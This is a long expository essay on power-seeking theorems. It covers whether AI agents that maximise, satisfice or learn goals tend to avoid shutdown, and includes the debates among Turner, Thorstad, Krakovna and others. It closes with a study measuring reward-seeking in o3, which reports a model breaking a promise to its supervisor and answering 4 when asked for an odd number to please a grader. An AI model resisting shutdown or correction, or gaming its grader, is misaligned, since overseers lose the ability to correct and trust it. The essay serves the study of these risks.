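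Nothing happens by chance in the eight-state building, so the argument there doesn't involve averaging by probability. In a random environment, the same argument could apply to a risk-weighted agent that chose a whole plan at the start, but the copy would have to match the full lottery over paths, not just the average time in each state. A coin flip that sends the agent to one of two rooms forever can give the same expected visits as a policy that divides its time between them, yet a risk-averse agent might prefer one to the other.

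The proof relies on completeness in the step where one side has the higher value. An agent with incomplete preferences might have no preference between left and right, and would then count for neither side. The proof also assumes a fixed goal, because it applies the same R at every step. It doesn't need to assume correct updating, because the agent already knows how the environment works and always sees which state it is in.

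### Assumptions about the environment

Assuming that an agent knows how its environment works is separate from assuming that it maximises utility, and can change which states look powerful. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent with astronomically many possible actions. From one state, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. From a second state, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth.

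With uniform rewards and no discounting, the first of these states has a POWER of 2/3 and the second has 3/4, the expected best of three draws. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so the best it can expect from the second state is 1/2, and for this agent the ranking is reversed. The agent lacks knowledge of the environment, but it may still be a maximiser, since it can pick the best of the policies it knows about. This therefore isn't a counterexample to the claim that maximisers seek options, as long as we count only the options the agent can find.

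The theorems' third assumption is a symmetry between options, which randomness can easily break. Suppose one door leads to one of two rooms and another leads to one of three, with each door's rooms equally likely. No relabelling of rooms can turn two chances of 1/2 into three chances of 1/3, so neither door's options contain a copy of the other's. The theorems therefore don't apply, even though the second door seems to offer more possibilities. Turner and colleagues hope future work will cover options that are only almost similar and environments the agent can't fully observe.

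Even when all the assumptions hold, an action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. Proposition B.1 gives an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Under uniform rewards, the first action has a 1/3 chance of being optimal and the second has a 2/3 chance. The first state gives access to every long-run option that matters from the second, plus more, but going there is a detour for most reward functions. POWER is an average over goals, so a state can have high POWER by being very good for a minority of them.

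POWER measures how well placed an agent is to get what it wants, not how much power it has over people. As Thorstad points out, an agent might want to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense when γ is close to 1. They write that they do not yet understand when seeking POWER would disempower others.

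### Goals that depend on actions

The theorems also assume that rewards depend only on states, not on how the agent reached them. To see how much this matters, suppose a robot can either cut the wire to a lamp or leave it alone, and then presses a red or a green button on each of two further steps. The lamp shows the colour of the last button pressed, or stays dark if the wire is cut.

Cutting the wire removes the robot's control over the lamp. Whether most goals count against this depends on what the goals can be about. Suppose the robot's utility function gives a different value to every outcome, and count the versions in its orbit:

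| What utility depends on | Outcomes if the robot cuts the wire | Outcomes if it leaves the wire | Share of versions that favour leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state of the lamp | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Everything the lamp shows | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Everything the lamp shows and every button pressed | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

With ten button presses, the share in the middle row would rise to 1,024 out of 1,025, while the other two would stay the same. There are far more possible sequences of observations than final states for the robot to care about, and losing control of the lamp rules out nearly all of those sequences. But if utility can also depend on which buttons the robot presses, cutting the wire doesn't reduce the number of possibilities, because the robot can still press red then green and might value doing so even if nothing happens. For every version that favours leaving the wire intact, another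 favours cutting it.

The robot in the last row still maximises utility perfectly, so the theorems need the assumption of utility over outcomes, at least when an agent that has lost control keeps acting. Shutdown may be different. A standard Markov decision process treats a shut-down agent as still choosing actions that have no effect, which gives the tie. If we instead count shutdown as a single history, because a machine that is really off takes no actions, four of the five remaining histories involve staying on, and the share goes back to 4/5.

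The tie shows only that counting goals no longer predicts what agents who care about their actions will do. It doesn't show that these agents are safe. Refusing to lie and valuing pressing red then green are both preferences about actions, but designers are much more likely to build the first kind into an AI. We would need to know which preferences about actions the agent has, including whether it has one against interfering with its off switch.

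### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad has criticised the use of these theorems in arguments about catastrophic risk, in 2024 and again in the 2026 paper. Both papers explicitly set aside the question of whether AI agents maximise expected utility. But one of the 2024 objections, which Thorstad calls the wise fool problem, concerns the model of the agent. People assume the agent is clever enough to disempower humanity, but model it with a simple form of reinforcement learning that couldn't capture even human thought. On this view, it is unclear how a result about rewards for states would carry over to an agent that weighs reasons for and against shutting down.

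The proof doesn't depend on how the agent thinks, so this objection is weaker than it might seem. The proof covers a sophisticated moral reasoner whose choices fit a utility function over states just as much as it covers a simple program. The objection is stronger if some of the agent's reasons are about its own conduct, such as a duty not to resist its operators, because a reward function over states that don't record the agent's actions can't express a duty like that.

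The Dreamland objection challenges the counting argument. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, its options include copies of everything the agent could do on the left or on the right. By Proposition 6.9, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland. With 1,000 dream states, independent uniform rewards and no discounting, entering would be optimal more than 99% of the time.

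Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems therefore face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger has an easy technical fix. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, they give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

*MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* responds to the charge that POWER depends on arbitrary modelling choices. It argues that the agent's architecture and the environment's dynamics determine the model, so we can't choose the states as we please. On this view, splitting shutdown into 1,000 states changes the count only if there really are 1,000 states that could differ in value under the agent's goal. An agent that only wants to make paperclips would value every dream state at zero and avoid them.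 This defends the theorems against the charge, but it also supports Thorstad's wider point, since we predicted what the paperclip maker would do from its actual goal, without counting other goals.

The 2026 paper develops this point under the name "motivational inertness". Thorstad considers an agent in the eight-state building that gives shutdown a value of 3, two other states 2, two states 1 and the rest 0, and so shuts down. By my count of the orbit, its reward function has 1,680 distinct versions. For an agent that maximises average reward, carrying on is better under 1,210 of them, shutting down is better under 321, and the two tie under 149. But the agent maximises its own values, so the other 1,679 versions don't affect what it does.

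In the 2024 paper, Thorstad argues that the number of permuted goals is irrelevant from the agent's point of view. From the outside, it matters only if slightly different designers or training could have given the agent one of those goals, and Thorstad doubts that this is generally true. For example, someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most permutations of a decent person's values favour one of these crimes, but this doesn't make the person likely to commit one, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't change that.

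This objection is about which goals an agent is likely to have, so it applies equally to maximisers and satisficers. It does undercut some conclusions people have drawn from the theorems. Turner, for instance, suggested in 2022 that an agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours. But counting the goals that conflict with ours does not tell us how likely an agent is to have one of them. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged this in the original paper, noting that counting gives every version equal weight and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

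The best reply is that the theorems still rule out some reasons for optimism. If a process for producing goals makes left more likely to be optimal than right, swapping the rewards it assigns to the two sides gives a process that does the opposite. So a process can't favour giving up options merely because it produces varied goals or treats all states alike. Favouring simple goals doesn't guarantee it either, because a program that computes a reward function favouring left needs only some extra code for the swap to compute one favouring right. This last argument is weak on its own, because the usual way of favouring simple programs halves a goal's weight for each extra bit of code, so 20 extra bits would make the goal about a million times less likely.

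Anyone who expects an agent to accept shutdown therefore has to identify something in its design or training that would make it treat shutdown differently from other outcomes. Thorstad suggests moral learning, through which a superintelligent agent with imperfect training could still work out that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include a training process, so we can't use it to determine whether an agent would learn this or act on it.

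## What holds for agents that satisfice, randomise or minimise

The proof for optimal policies relies on two properties of maxima, and many other ways of choosing have similar properties. Turner and Tadepalli used this similarity to extend the theorems to agents that settle for a good enough outcome, choose partly at random or seek the worst outcome.

Their running example is a simplified game of Pac-Man. The player stands at a fork, with a deadly ghost on the left and a cherry and an apple within reach on the right. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser goes left only when death has utility 10, which happens in two of the six orders.

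### Retargetability

A decision rule here takes a parameter θ and returns a probability for each outcome. For a maximiser, θ is the utility function. Let A be the set containing only death and B the set containing the two fruits, and write p(A|θ) for the probability that the rule picks something in A. A version of θ favours whichever set the rule is more likely to pick from. The rule is simply retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that, for every θ,

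if p(A|θ) > p(B|θ), then p(A|φθ) < p(B|φθ).

A maximiser meets this condition. It goes left only if death has the highest utility, and swapping the utilities of death and the cherry gives the cherry the highest utility instead.

For every simply retargetable rule, at least as many versions of θ in each orbit favour B as favour A (Proposition 3.4). The proof is the pairing argument used for optimal policies, with φ as the swap.

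Theorem 3.6 gives a stronger count when several permutations work. It needs n permutations that meet three conditions:

- Each permutation turns every version that favours A into one that favours B.
- The new version is still among the parameters we are considering.
- Two different permutations never produce the same version, even from different starting points.

If so, then in every orbit

number of versions favouring B ≥ n × number of versions favouring A.

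To see why, suppose k versions favour A. The first permutation turns them into k different versions that favour B. The second produces another k, and the third condition guarantees that none of these is a repeat. The n permutations together give nk different versions that favour B. In the Pac-Man example, two orders favour death. Swapping death with the cherry gives two orders that favour a fruit, and swapping death with the apple gives two more.

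The third condition is easy to overlook. Turner and Tadepalli describe a rule that favours death in three of the six orders and fruit in the other three, and either swap turns any death order into a fruit order. Applying both swaps to each of the three death orders produces every fruit order twice, so there are as many fruit orders as death orders, not twice as many.

The second condition matters when designers would never use some of the permuted goals. If every utility function they would consider assigns death a utility of 10, both swaps produce functions outside that set, and the theorem doesn't apply.

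### Rules that depend only on expected utility

Theorem A.13 shows that any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options is retargetable, however it uses them, if the environment has the right symmetry. B must contain n copies of A, and the swap that produces each copy must leave the other copies and the overall menu unchanged.

The proof resembles the one for optimal policies. Let φ swap A with one of its copies, φA, and suppose the rule favours A under the utility function u. Then

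p(B|φu) ≥ p(φA|φu) = p(A|u) > p(B|u) ≥ p(φA|u) = p(A|φu).

The two outer inequalities hold because B contains φA, so the rule is at least as likely to pick from B as from φA. The equalities hold because relabelling the outcomes and their utilities together leaves every expected utility unchanged. The rule therefore favours B under φu.

Proposition A.11 applies this reasoning to seven rules:

- choosing a best option, where both sets count as optimal if they tie
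- choosing at random among the best options
- choosing a worst option
- Boltzmann choice
- drawing k options at random and taking the best of them
- satisficing
- quantilising with a uniform base distribution.

For Pac-Man, the chance of survival under four of these rules is as follows:

| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann, T = 1 | Satisficer, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
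| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Average | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann chooser each favour survival in four orders and death in two. The satisficer strictly favours survival only in the two orders where death is the only outcome below its threshold. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both meet the threshold, so the satisficer is equally likely to live or die.

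Turner and Tadepalli's numbers for the satisficer agree with these, but their caption wrongly gives the share of orders that strictly favour survival as two-thirds for all four rules. For the satisficer, it is one-third. The theorem still holds, because it requires at least twice as many orders to strictly favour survival as to strictly disfavour it, and the counts here are two and zero. In general, it guarantees that at least n/(n+1) of the versions make B at least as likely as A, with ties included in that share.

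For a satisficer, the strength of the guarantee depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 is good enough, so the satisficer behaves like a maximiser. With a threshold of 0, every outcome is good enough, so it survives two-thirds of the time whatever the order. With a threshold of 11, no outcome is good enough, and the paper's definition gives every option a probability of zero. All six orders are then ties, so the theorem holds trivially.

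The averages in the bottom row are equal because each utility belongs to death, the cherry and the apple equally often across the six orders. A rule that depends only on utilities, and always picks something, must therefore pick each outcome a third of the time on average. Pac-Man survives in two of the three outcomes, so if all six orders were equally likely, every such rule would give him a two-thirds chance of survival. The decision rule affects only how that chance is spread across the orders.

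Turner and colleagues showed that, for an agent that maximises its average reward in the eight-state building, at least as many versions of any reward function favour carrying on as favour shutting down. Turner and Tadepalli raise this to at least three times as many, because larger sets of options give larger ratios and the agent can stay forever in any of three rooms. Thorstad's example of an agent that prefers shutdown fits the new bound, since 1,210 versions of its reward function favour carrying on and 321 favour shutting down.

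But having more options isn't enough without the copies. Suppose Pac-Man can either die or take one of two gambles, the first giving a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, and the second reversing those odds. The cherry, the apple and death have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 in some order. If death is worth 9, the better gamble is worth 7, and if death is worth 10, the better gamble is worth only 6.3. A maximiser therefore dies in four of the six orders, even though it has two ways to live and only one way to die. No swap of outcomes turns certain death into a gamble, so B contains no copy of A.

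### Rules outside the list

The result for quantilisers requires a uniform base distribution. This is a serious restriction because people don't choose evenly among everything they could do. Suppose the base distribution gives death 80% and each of the two fruits 10%, and the quantiliser keeps the top half. Its chance of survival is then 0 if death is the best outcome, 0.2 if death is second and 0.4 if death is worst, so death is more likely than survival under all six orderings of the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to any base distribution in which every option in B is at least as likely as every option in A, a condition this example doesn't meet.

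An agent with risk-weighted utility isn't on the list either, because its choices depend on more than expected utilities. But the proof requires only that relabelling everything together changes nothing and that a larger set is at least as likely to contain the choice. The paper's Lemma B.9 states the result for any rule with these properties. Risk-weighted utility has both, provided that the options are full lotteries over outcomes. The result therefore doesn't depend on the agent averaging utilities by probability or choosing the best option.

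Whether the completeness assumption can be replaced depends on what the agent does when it has no preference. Suppose an agent has two utility functions, which score death, cherry and apple as 10, 5, 0 and as 0, 5, 10. The functions rank every pair of outcomes in opposite orders, so the agent has no preference between any two. If it then picks at random, it survives two-thirds of the time, however the scores are permuted. If it instead keeps to a default unless it prefers another outcome, and the default is death, it dies under every permutation. The relabelling step fails for this second rule because the rule singles out one outcome regardless of its utility.

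Dropping optimality also makes "most" harder to interpret. Suppose a decision rule chooses among three options, X, Y and Z, and its parameter has three settings. Across those settings, it picks X with probabilities 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, Y with 3/6, 1/6 and 2/6, and Z with 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6. X is more likely than Y at two of the three settings, Y is more likely than Z at two, and Z is more likely than X at two. These comparisons form a cycle, so they can't rank the options. For a maximiser, each option is either optimal or not at each setting, so majority comparisons can't form a cycle.

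### What the generality costs

The theorem covers minimisers, which isn't very surprising, since minimising u is the same as maximising −u. The random chooser ignores utility and picks one of the three outcomes at random, so its chance of survival is two-thirds for every parameter. By the paper's definition it tends to seek power, yet it has no goal that staying alive could serve. Showing that a rule tends to pick survival therefore doesn't show that an agent following it wants to survive.

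The random chooser still needs to be competent, because it has to bring about the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare driving to a randomly chosen destination with turning the steering wheel at random. If Pac-Man turned left or right at random at ten forks in a maze, each with a ghost down one branch, he would survive about once in a thousand attempts. The theorem applies to choices between outcomes the agent knows how to reach.

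One of the paper's examples has no utility function. Its parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives if it is any of the other five. Swapping 1 with another number retargets the rule, so the main theorems don't need utilities. But apart from this example and the random chooser, nearly all the rules in the paper use some score for outcomes or actions, and Theorem A.13 requires expected utilities. The paper shows that its results hold for many agents that have utility functions but don't maximise them, which is a weaker claim than that an agent needn't have a utility function.

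Tarsney includes the paper among the theorems that assume reward maximisation or training for it. That describes the 2021 theorems better than the ones in this paper, since Theorem 3.6 works for any parameter that we can permute. Tarsney also complains that such theorems assume a lot about the agent's situation, and this still applies because these theorems require copies.

The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always picks death, because no permutation of the rule's parameter changes its choice, so the rule isn't retargetable. Designers might want a less crude version of this rule, an agent that accepts shutdown whatever else it is trying to do. Such an agent could still be retargetable from one task to another, since retargetability is always relative to two particular sets of outcomes. A useful assistant needs it between tasks, but not necessarily between shutdown and everything else.

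Thorstad expects many of the objections to the 2021 theorems to apply to later theorems that extend them. The objection about motivation clearly does, because a theorem that covers more decision rules still doesn't show which goal any agent has.

Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results do not prove anyone will build AI that takes power from people. They add that a tendency to avoid being switched off can be harmless, as in a robotic mapmaker whose owners want it to keep itself running.

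### Montezuma's Revenge

The paper goes beyond three outcomes by analysing *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game was notoriously hard for reinforcement learning because rewards are rare.

The player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. If θ assigns rewards directly to the first action, a maximiser favours something other than "down" by four to one. If every action except "down" is fatal, an agent with rewards for actions would still usually avoid "down" and die, while most reward functions over later outcomes would make "down" optimal. The prediction reverses when we change what the goals are about, even though both agents maximise. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

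They extend the four-to-one result to an agent that learns the five rewards by trial and error. On each of 100 trials it usually repeats the action that looks best, but with probability ε it tries another. If one action is strictly best, the chance of learning to choose it is at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰.

The proof treats this chance as close to 1. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 92%, which is high enough for the argument. At ε = 0.01 it is only 22%, so the proof works only if the agent explores enough.

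The longer analysis asks whether an agent will have left the first room by step 1,000. The support for the answers varies a lot:

| Agent | Does it tend to leave? | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a reachable final screen at random | Yes, whatever the parameter | Follows from there being more screens that require leaving |
| Maximises a reward for the final screen | Yes, for most reward functions | Proof, assuming there are more such screens |
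| Maximises a reward for the items it holds | Yes, by at least three to one | Proof for positive rewards |
| DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm | No, whatever the items are worth | Inference from a published score |
| A learner that can explore three more rooms | Yes, for most rewards considered | Informal argument |
| Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm built for exploration | Probably | Informal argument |

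For the second agent, θ assigns a reward to every possible final screen. Leaving the room gives access to far more combinations of scores, inventories and locations, so the screens that require leaving contain many copies of the rest. The ratio in the theorem is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. Turner and Tadepalli argue that this ratio is large but don't count the screens. They add that an agent could leave, come back and end on a screen it could have reached by staying, which only increases the number of runs in which the agent leaves.

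Designers don't usually set a separate reward for every screen, so the paper also considers rewards with four adjustable numbers, one for each kind of item. The agent can end up with a key or nothing if it stays in the first room, and with a sword, a torch or an amulet if it leaves. Swapping the key's value with the value of any of those three gives the ratio of three to one. The proposition covers all values, but the proof establishes it only for positive ones.

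DQN is an example of how a learner can be too weak to be retargetable. A 2015 paper by Nair and colleagues reported that basic DQN scored zero in this game, and Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never reached the first key. All the other items are in rooms the agent can't enter without that key. If the only rewards are for items, DQN therefore receives zero reward throughout training, whatever the four numbers are. It learns the same behaviour in every case, so swapping the numbers can't make it leave the first room.

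Suppose a learner can explore three more rooms and bring back a sword. The paper argues that if this learner stays in the first room, it must value the key more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. But the paper also says the learner can end up with both items. If both values are positive, having both is worth more than having the key alone, so a learner that reliably found its best option would always leave the first room. The swap then matters only for a learner that doesn't reliably find its best option.

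The argument also has to exclude reward functions that assign zero to every item. Swapping the items' rewards leaves such a function unchanged, so if an agent with no rewards stays in the room, as Turner and Tadepalli expect, that single case violates the definition of retargetability.

### Does better training make agents more retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, based on the contrast between DQN and Go-Explore, that more impressive training methods are generally more retargetable. A good method should work for many tasks. If the only reward is for being in the starting position, almost any method can teach an agent to stay there. If we move that reward to the end of the game, only a method that explores well can teach the agent to finish. Being able to do both is part of what makes a method impressive, and it also makes the method retargetable.

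They call this speculation, and there is little evidence for it. The paper reports no training runs and bases the comparison on one game and on what other researchers had published about the two algorithms. A related conjecture, also unproved, is that if a procedure gets closer and closer to a retargetable rule as it runs, it will show the same tendencies after some finite time, under mild conditions. Even if this is true, it doesn't tell us how long that would take.

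The conjecture is most plausible for outcomes that designers want to be able to choose between, and less convincing for shutdown. Developers could train an agent to do thousands of tasks and to stop on request during any of them. Better training might then improve both its performance on the tasks and its reliability at stopping.

Still, the Montezuma's Revenge analysis gives a reason not to judge capable agents by weak ones. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that reinforcement learning agents posed no danger because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown. DQN stays in the first room however much we value a sword, but this doesn't show whether an agent that could reach the sword would also stay.

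## What the theorems say about goals learned in training

The theorems count every version of a reward function, but training rules many of them out. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar of DeepMind counted only the goals that training leaves open. They argue that an agent with one of these goals will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

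### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar assume that a reinforcement learning agent ends up with a goal, which they model as a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. They divide the states of the world into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. A reward function belongs to the *training-compatible goal set* if it makes the agent's action optimal in every state the agent visited.

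In the video game CoinRun, the player runs through a level to reach a coin. The coin is always at the far end in training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the agent's behaviour. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, and the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

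The set contains far more than these two goals, which are the ones a person would think of first. For example, a function that matches the training rewards but rewards standing next to one particular wall in new levels also fits the data.

### The choice between shutting down and carrying on

Krakovna and Kramar then consider the agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. They assume that every state it can reach from there, including the shutdown state, is also new, and that no reward is negative. They also assume that the agent can reach at least one state it can keep returning to, and that it doesn't discount the future too steeply.

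In the model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but collects the reward of a recurrent state s on every visit. "Not too steeply" means that the expected number of discounted visits to s, counting from the next step, is greater than 1.

If shutting down is optimal, then

r(shutdown) ≥ V·r(s) > r(s).

Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down no longer optimal, because going to s and returning to it is then worth at least V·r(shutdown), while shutting down is worth only r(s). Both states are new, so the swap doesn't change any reward the agent received in training. If n recurrent states meet the condition, there are n swaps, and each moves the high reward to a different state. By Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on retargetable rules, there are then at least n versions that avoid shutdown for every one that chooses it. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n+1) of the versions avoid shutdown.

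Suppose a robot trained in a factory is moved to a warehouse with three bays, one, two and three steps away. It can stay in any bay forever, so the discounted visits to the three bays are 1/(1−γ), γ/(1−γ) and γ²/(1−γ). At γ = 0.55 these are 2.2, 1.2 and 0.7, so only the nearest two bays count and the bound is 2/3. At γ = 0.9 all three count and the bound is 3/4.

The proof has two small gaps. The strict inequality holds only if r(s) is positive. A robot that cares only about the factory assigns zero to everything in the warehouse, so no swap changes its indifference. However, a uniform draw would almost never pick such a goal.

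The other gap is that a swapped goal may not fit the training data. Suppose the robot could have walked from the factory into the warehouse during training but never did. A goal with a huge reward for one of the bays would have made that walk optimal, so it doesn't fit what the robot did. The swapped goal is sure to fit only if the robot couldn't have reached the new states in training, and Krakovna and Kramar don't list this as an assumption.

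### What replaces optimality

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns some goal, which need not be the reward its designers chose. They also assume that training picks this goal uniformly at random from the goals compatible with training, and that the agent acts optimally for it in new situations. The agent is therefore still a utility maximiser, but its utility function is learned in training rather than specified by its designers.

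The assumption that the agent acts optimally is the easiest to weaken. Suppose the robot in the warehouse chooses between shutting down and settling in one of the bays. A satisficer favours shutting down only if shutting down meets its threshold and no bay does. After the swap, the bay with the high reward meets the threshold and shutting down doesn't. A Boltzmann chooser favours shutting down only if it is worth more than every bay, and the swap makes one bay worth more than shutting down. The n-to-one count therefore holds for both, so either rule can replace optimal choice in this setting.

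The result depends much more on the rule against negative rewards. Suppose there is a single bay one step away, γ = 0.9, and the rewards for the bay and for shutting down are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Staying in the bay is worth ten times the bay's reward, so shutting down is better only 5% of the time. If both rewards are lowered by 1, so that they range from −1 to 0, shutting down is better 95% of the time, because the robot then receives a negative reward once instead of on every step.

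In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward forever, and the chance would be 50% in both cases. So in this example the prediction comes from how we score being switched off, and the robot is a perfect maximiser throughout. Designers do use negative rewards. In the mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), for instance, an agent loses 0.1 for every step that doesn't reach the goal.

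The theorem also applies only if the shutdown state is new, meaning that the agent's training never involved shutdown. If developers train an agent to stop on request, its goal has to fit that behaviour too, so we can no longer swap the shutdown reward freely.

### Turner's objection

Turner, whose theorems Krakovna and Kramar built on, objected to the paper in a public exchange with Krakovna. The objection draws on an argument Turner had made in 2022 under the title "Reward is not the optimization target". In many reinforcement learning algorithms, reward affects the agent only through an update of roughly this form:

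change in weights = learning rate × advantage × gradient of log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network takes action a in state s, and the advantage is how much better the result was than expected. The update makes successful actions more likely by strengthening whatever in the network produced them. The network doesn't need to represent reward for this to work, let alone have it as a goal. Turner prefers to call the reward function a "reinforcement function" so that people don't mistake it for the agent's goal.

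Krakovna and Kramar accept that the agent may not pursue the training reward. They assume instead that its goal is drawn uniformly at random from all the goals compatible with training, and Turner objected to this assumption. Turner had studied a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which in training was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Turner had predicted that in new mazes the mouse would tend to head for the top right and look for cheese more keenly once there, and it did. A uniform draw makes that result extremely unlikely, because most reward functions that fit the training have nothing to do with cheese or the top right in new mazes.

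CoinRun raises the same problem. If a new level has 200 places where the player could stop, each with an independent random reward, there is a 1% chance that the place with the highest reward is the coin or the end of the level. The agent still ran to the end.

Krakovna granted that the compatible set doesn't predict how a network will generalise, but argued that it still predicts a tendency to seek power. Krakovna said the motivations Turner described seemed to be training-compatible goals in a broader sense than the paper's, and expected a system pursuing them to show some of this tendency. Turner agreed that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but denied that they are likely to hold.

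Another participant defended reward functions by pointing out that a policy can be optimal for one even if no part of the network computes it, which is the as-if sense of maximising. Turner replied that we can nearly always find a function that fits behaviour we have already seen, so we should judge the assumption by whether it predicts behaviour in advance. Turner also weakly suspected that the mouse's priorities changed with its position in the maze, which would mean the network also lacks a fixed goal.

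Turner has the stronger argument about the uniform draw. If it gives the wrong odds for coins and corners, we have no reason to read n/(n+1) as the probability that a trained agent avoids shutdown. Krakovna's reply is still plausible, but it rests on a different argument, about whether staying on would serve the motivations that training is likely to produce. In CoinRun, both natural goals require the player to keep going until it reaches the coin or the end of the level, and we can see that without counting anything.

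In the same exchange, Turner wrote that they regretted the thousands of hours they had spent on the power-seeking theorems and sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both papers. Turner thinks that treating reward functions as goals makes readers worse at reasoning about real trained systems, but didn't say that the proofs were wrong.

### Which goals reinforcement learning favours

To measure what a uniform draw leaves out, Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in small mazes. Twelve agents had one goal throughout, and the other 96 switched to a second goal after three million steps and trained for three million more. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

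The agents had never been trained to choose between objects in this way, but a single score for each object predicted nearly 90% of the preferences that Brown and Young had held back for testing. The agents tended to pursue objects that shared features with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Under a uniform draw, an agent trained to find a red cross would be no more likely to pursue a blue cross than a black ring.

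The order of training mattered too. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. Two agents trained on the same pair of goals in opposite orders could therefore end up with quite different preferences. These were small networks in toy mazes, and none had the option of shutting down. But the experiment shows that training history can make some compatible goals much more likely than others.

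For language models, the developers of a model called Beam give a simple account of how this happens in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They compare a behaviour's spread during reinforcement learning to natural selection. If it occurs in a fraction p of the model's attempts and has an average advantage A, then after each batch

gain in log-weight = c × p × A,

where c is a constant of the training recipe. They found that a behaviour's prevalence can change dramatically during training, and that they could predict the change better by combining its starting rate with its advantage than from the starting rate alone.

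The formula gives a reason to doubt the uniform draw. Two goals that produce the same behaviour in training earn the same reward, so they have the same advantage. If that advantage is positive, the goal that was more common at the start gains weight faster. For a language model, the starting rates depend on the text and example answers it learned from before reinforcement learning.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a similar mixture of selection and starting rates. In this model, a motivation can be as small as wanting an opening bracket to have a closing one. Training can favour hundreds of such motivations without giving the system a long-term goal. In that case, the theorem's assumption that the agent learned a goal over future states would be false.

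### When the aim is to please the grader

Turner's argument leaves open whether some systems come to pursue reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the process that scores its outputs, rewards. A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to help its user behave identically as long as the grader rewards helping. To tell them apart, the team changed what the model believed its grader rewards.

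They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that some other authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If the copies write different code, each in the style it believes the grader likes, the model is siding with the grader. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

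gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the other authority prefers it.

The team applied this to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each stage they trained 36 versions, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on some other tasks.

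They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table gives how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The method also worked fairly well on models whose aims were known. The team had trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and the measure mostly identified the right aim. It failed for the version trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. In another check, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points on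 one coding style. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

Some of this behaviour is visible without any special training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, describes a case in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

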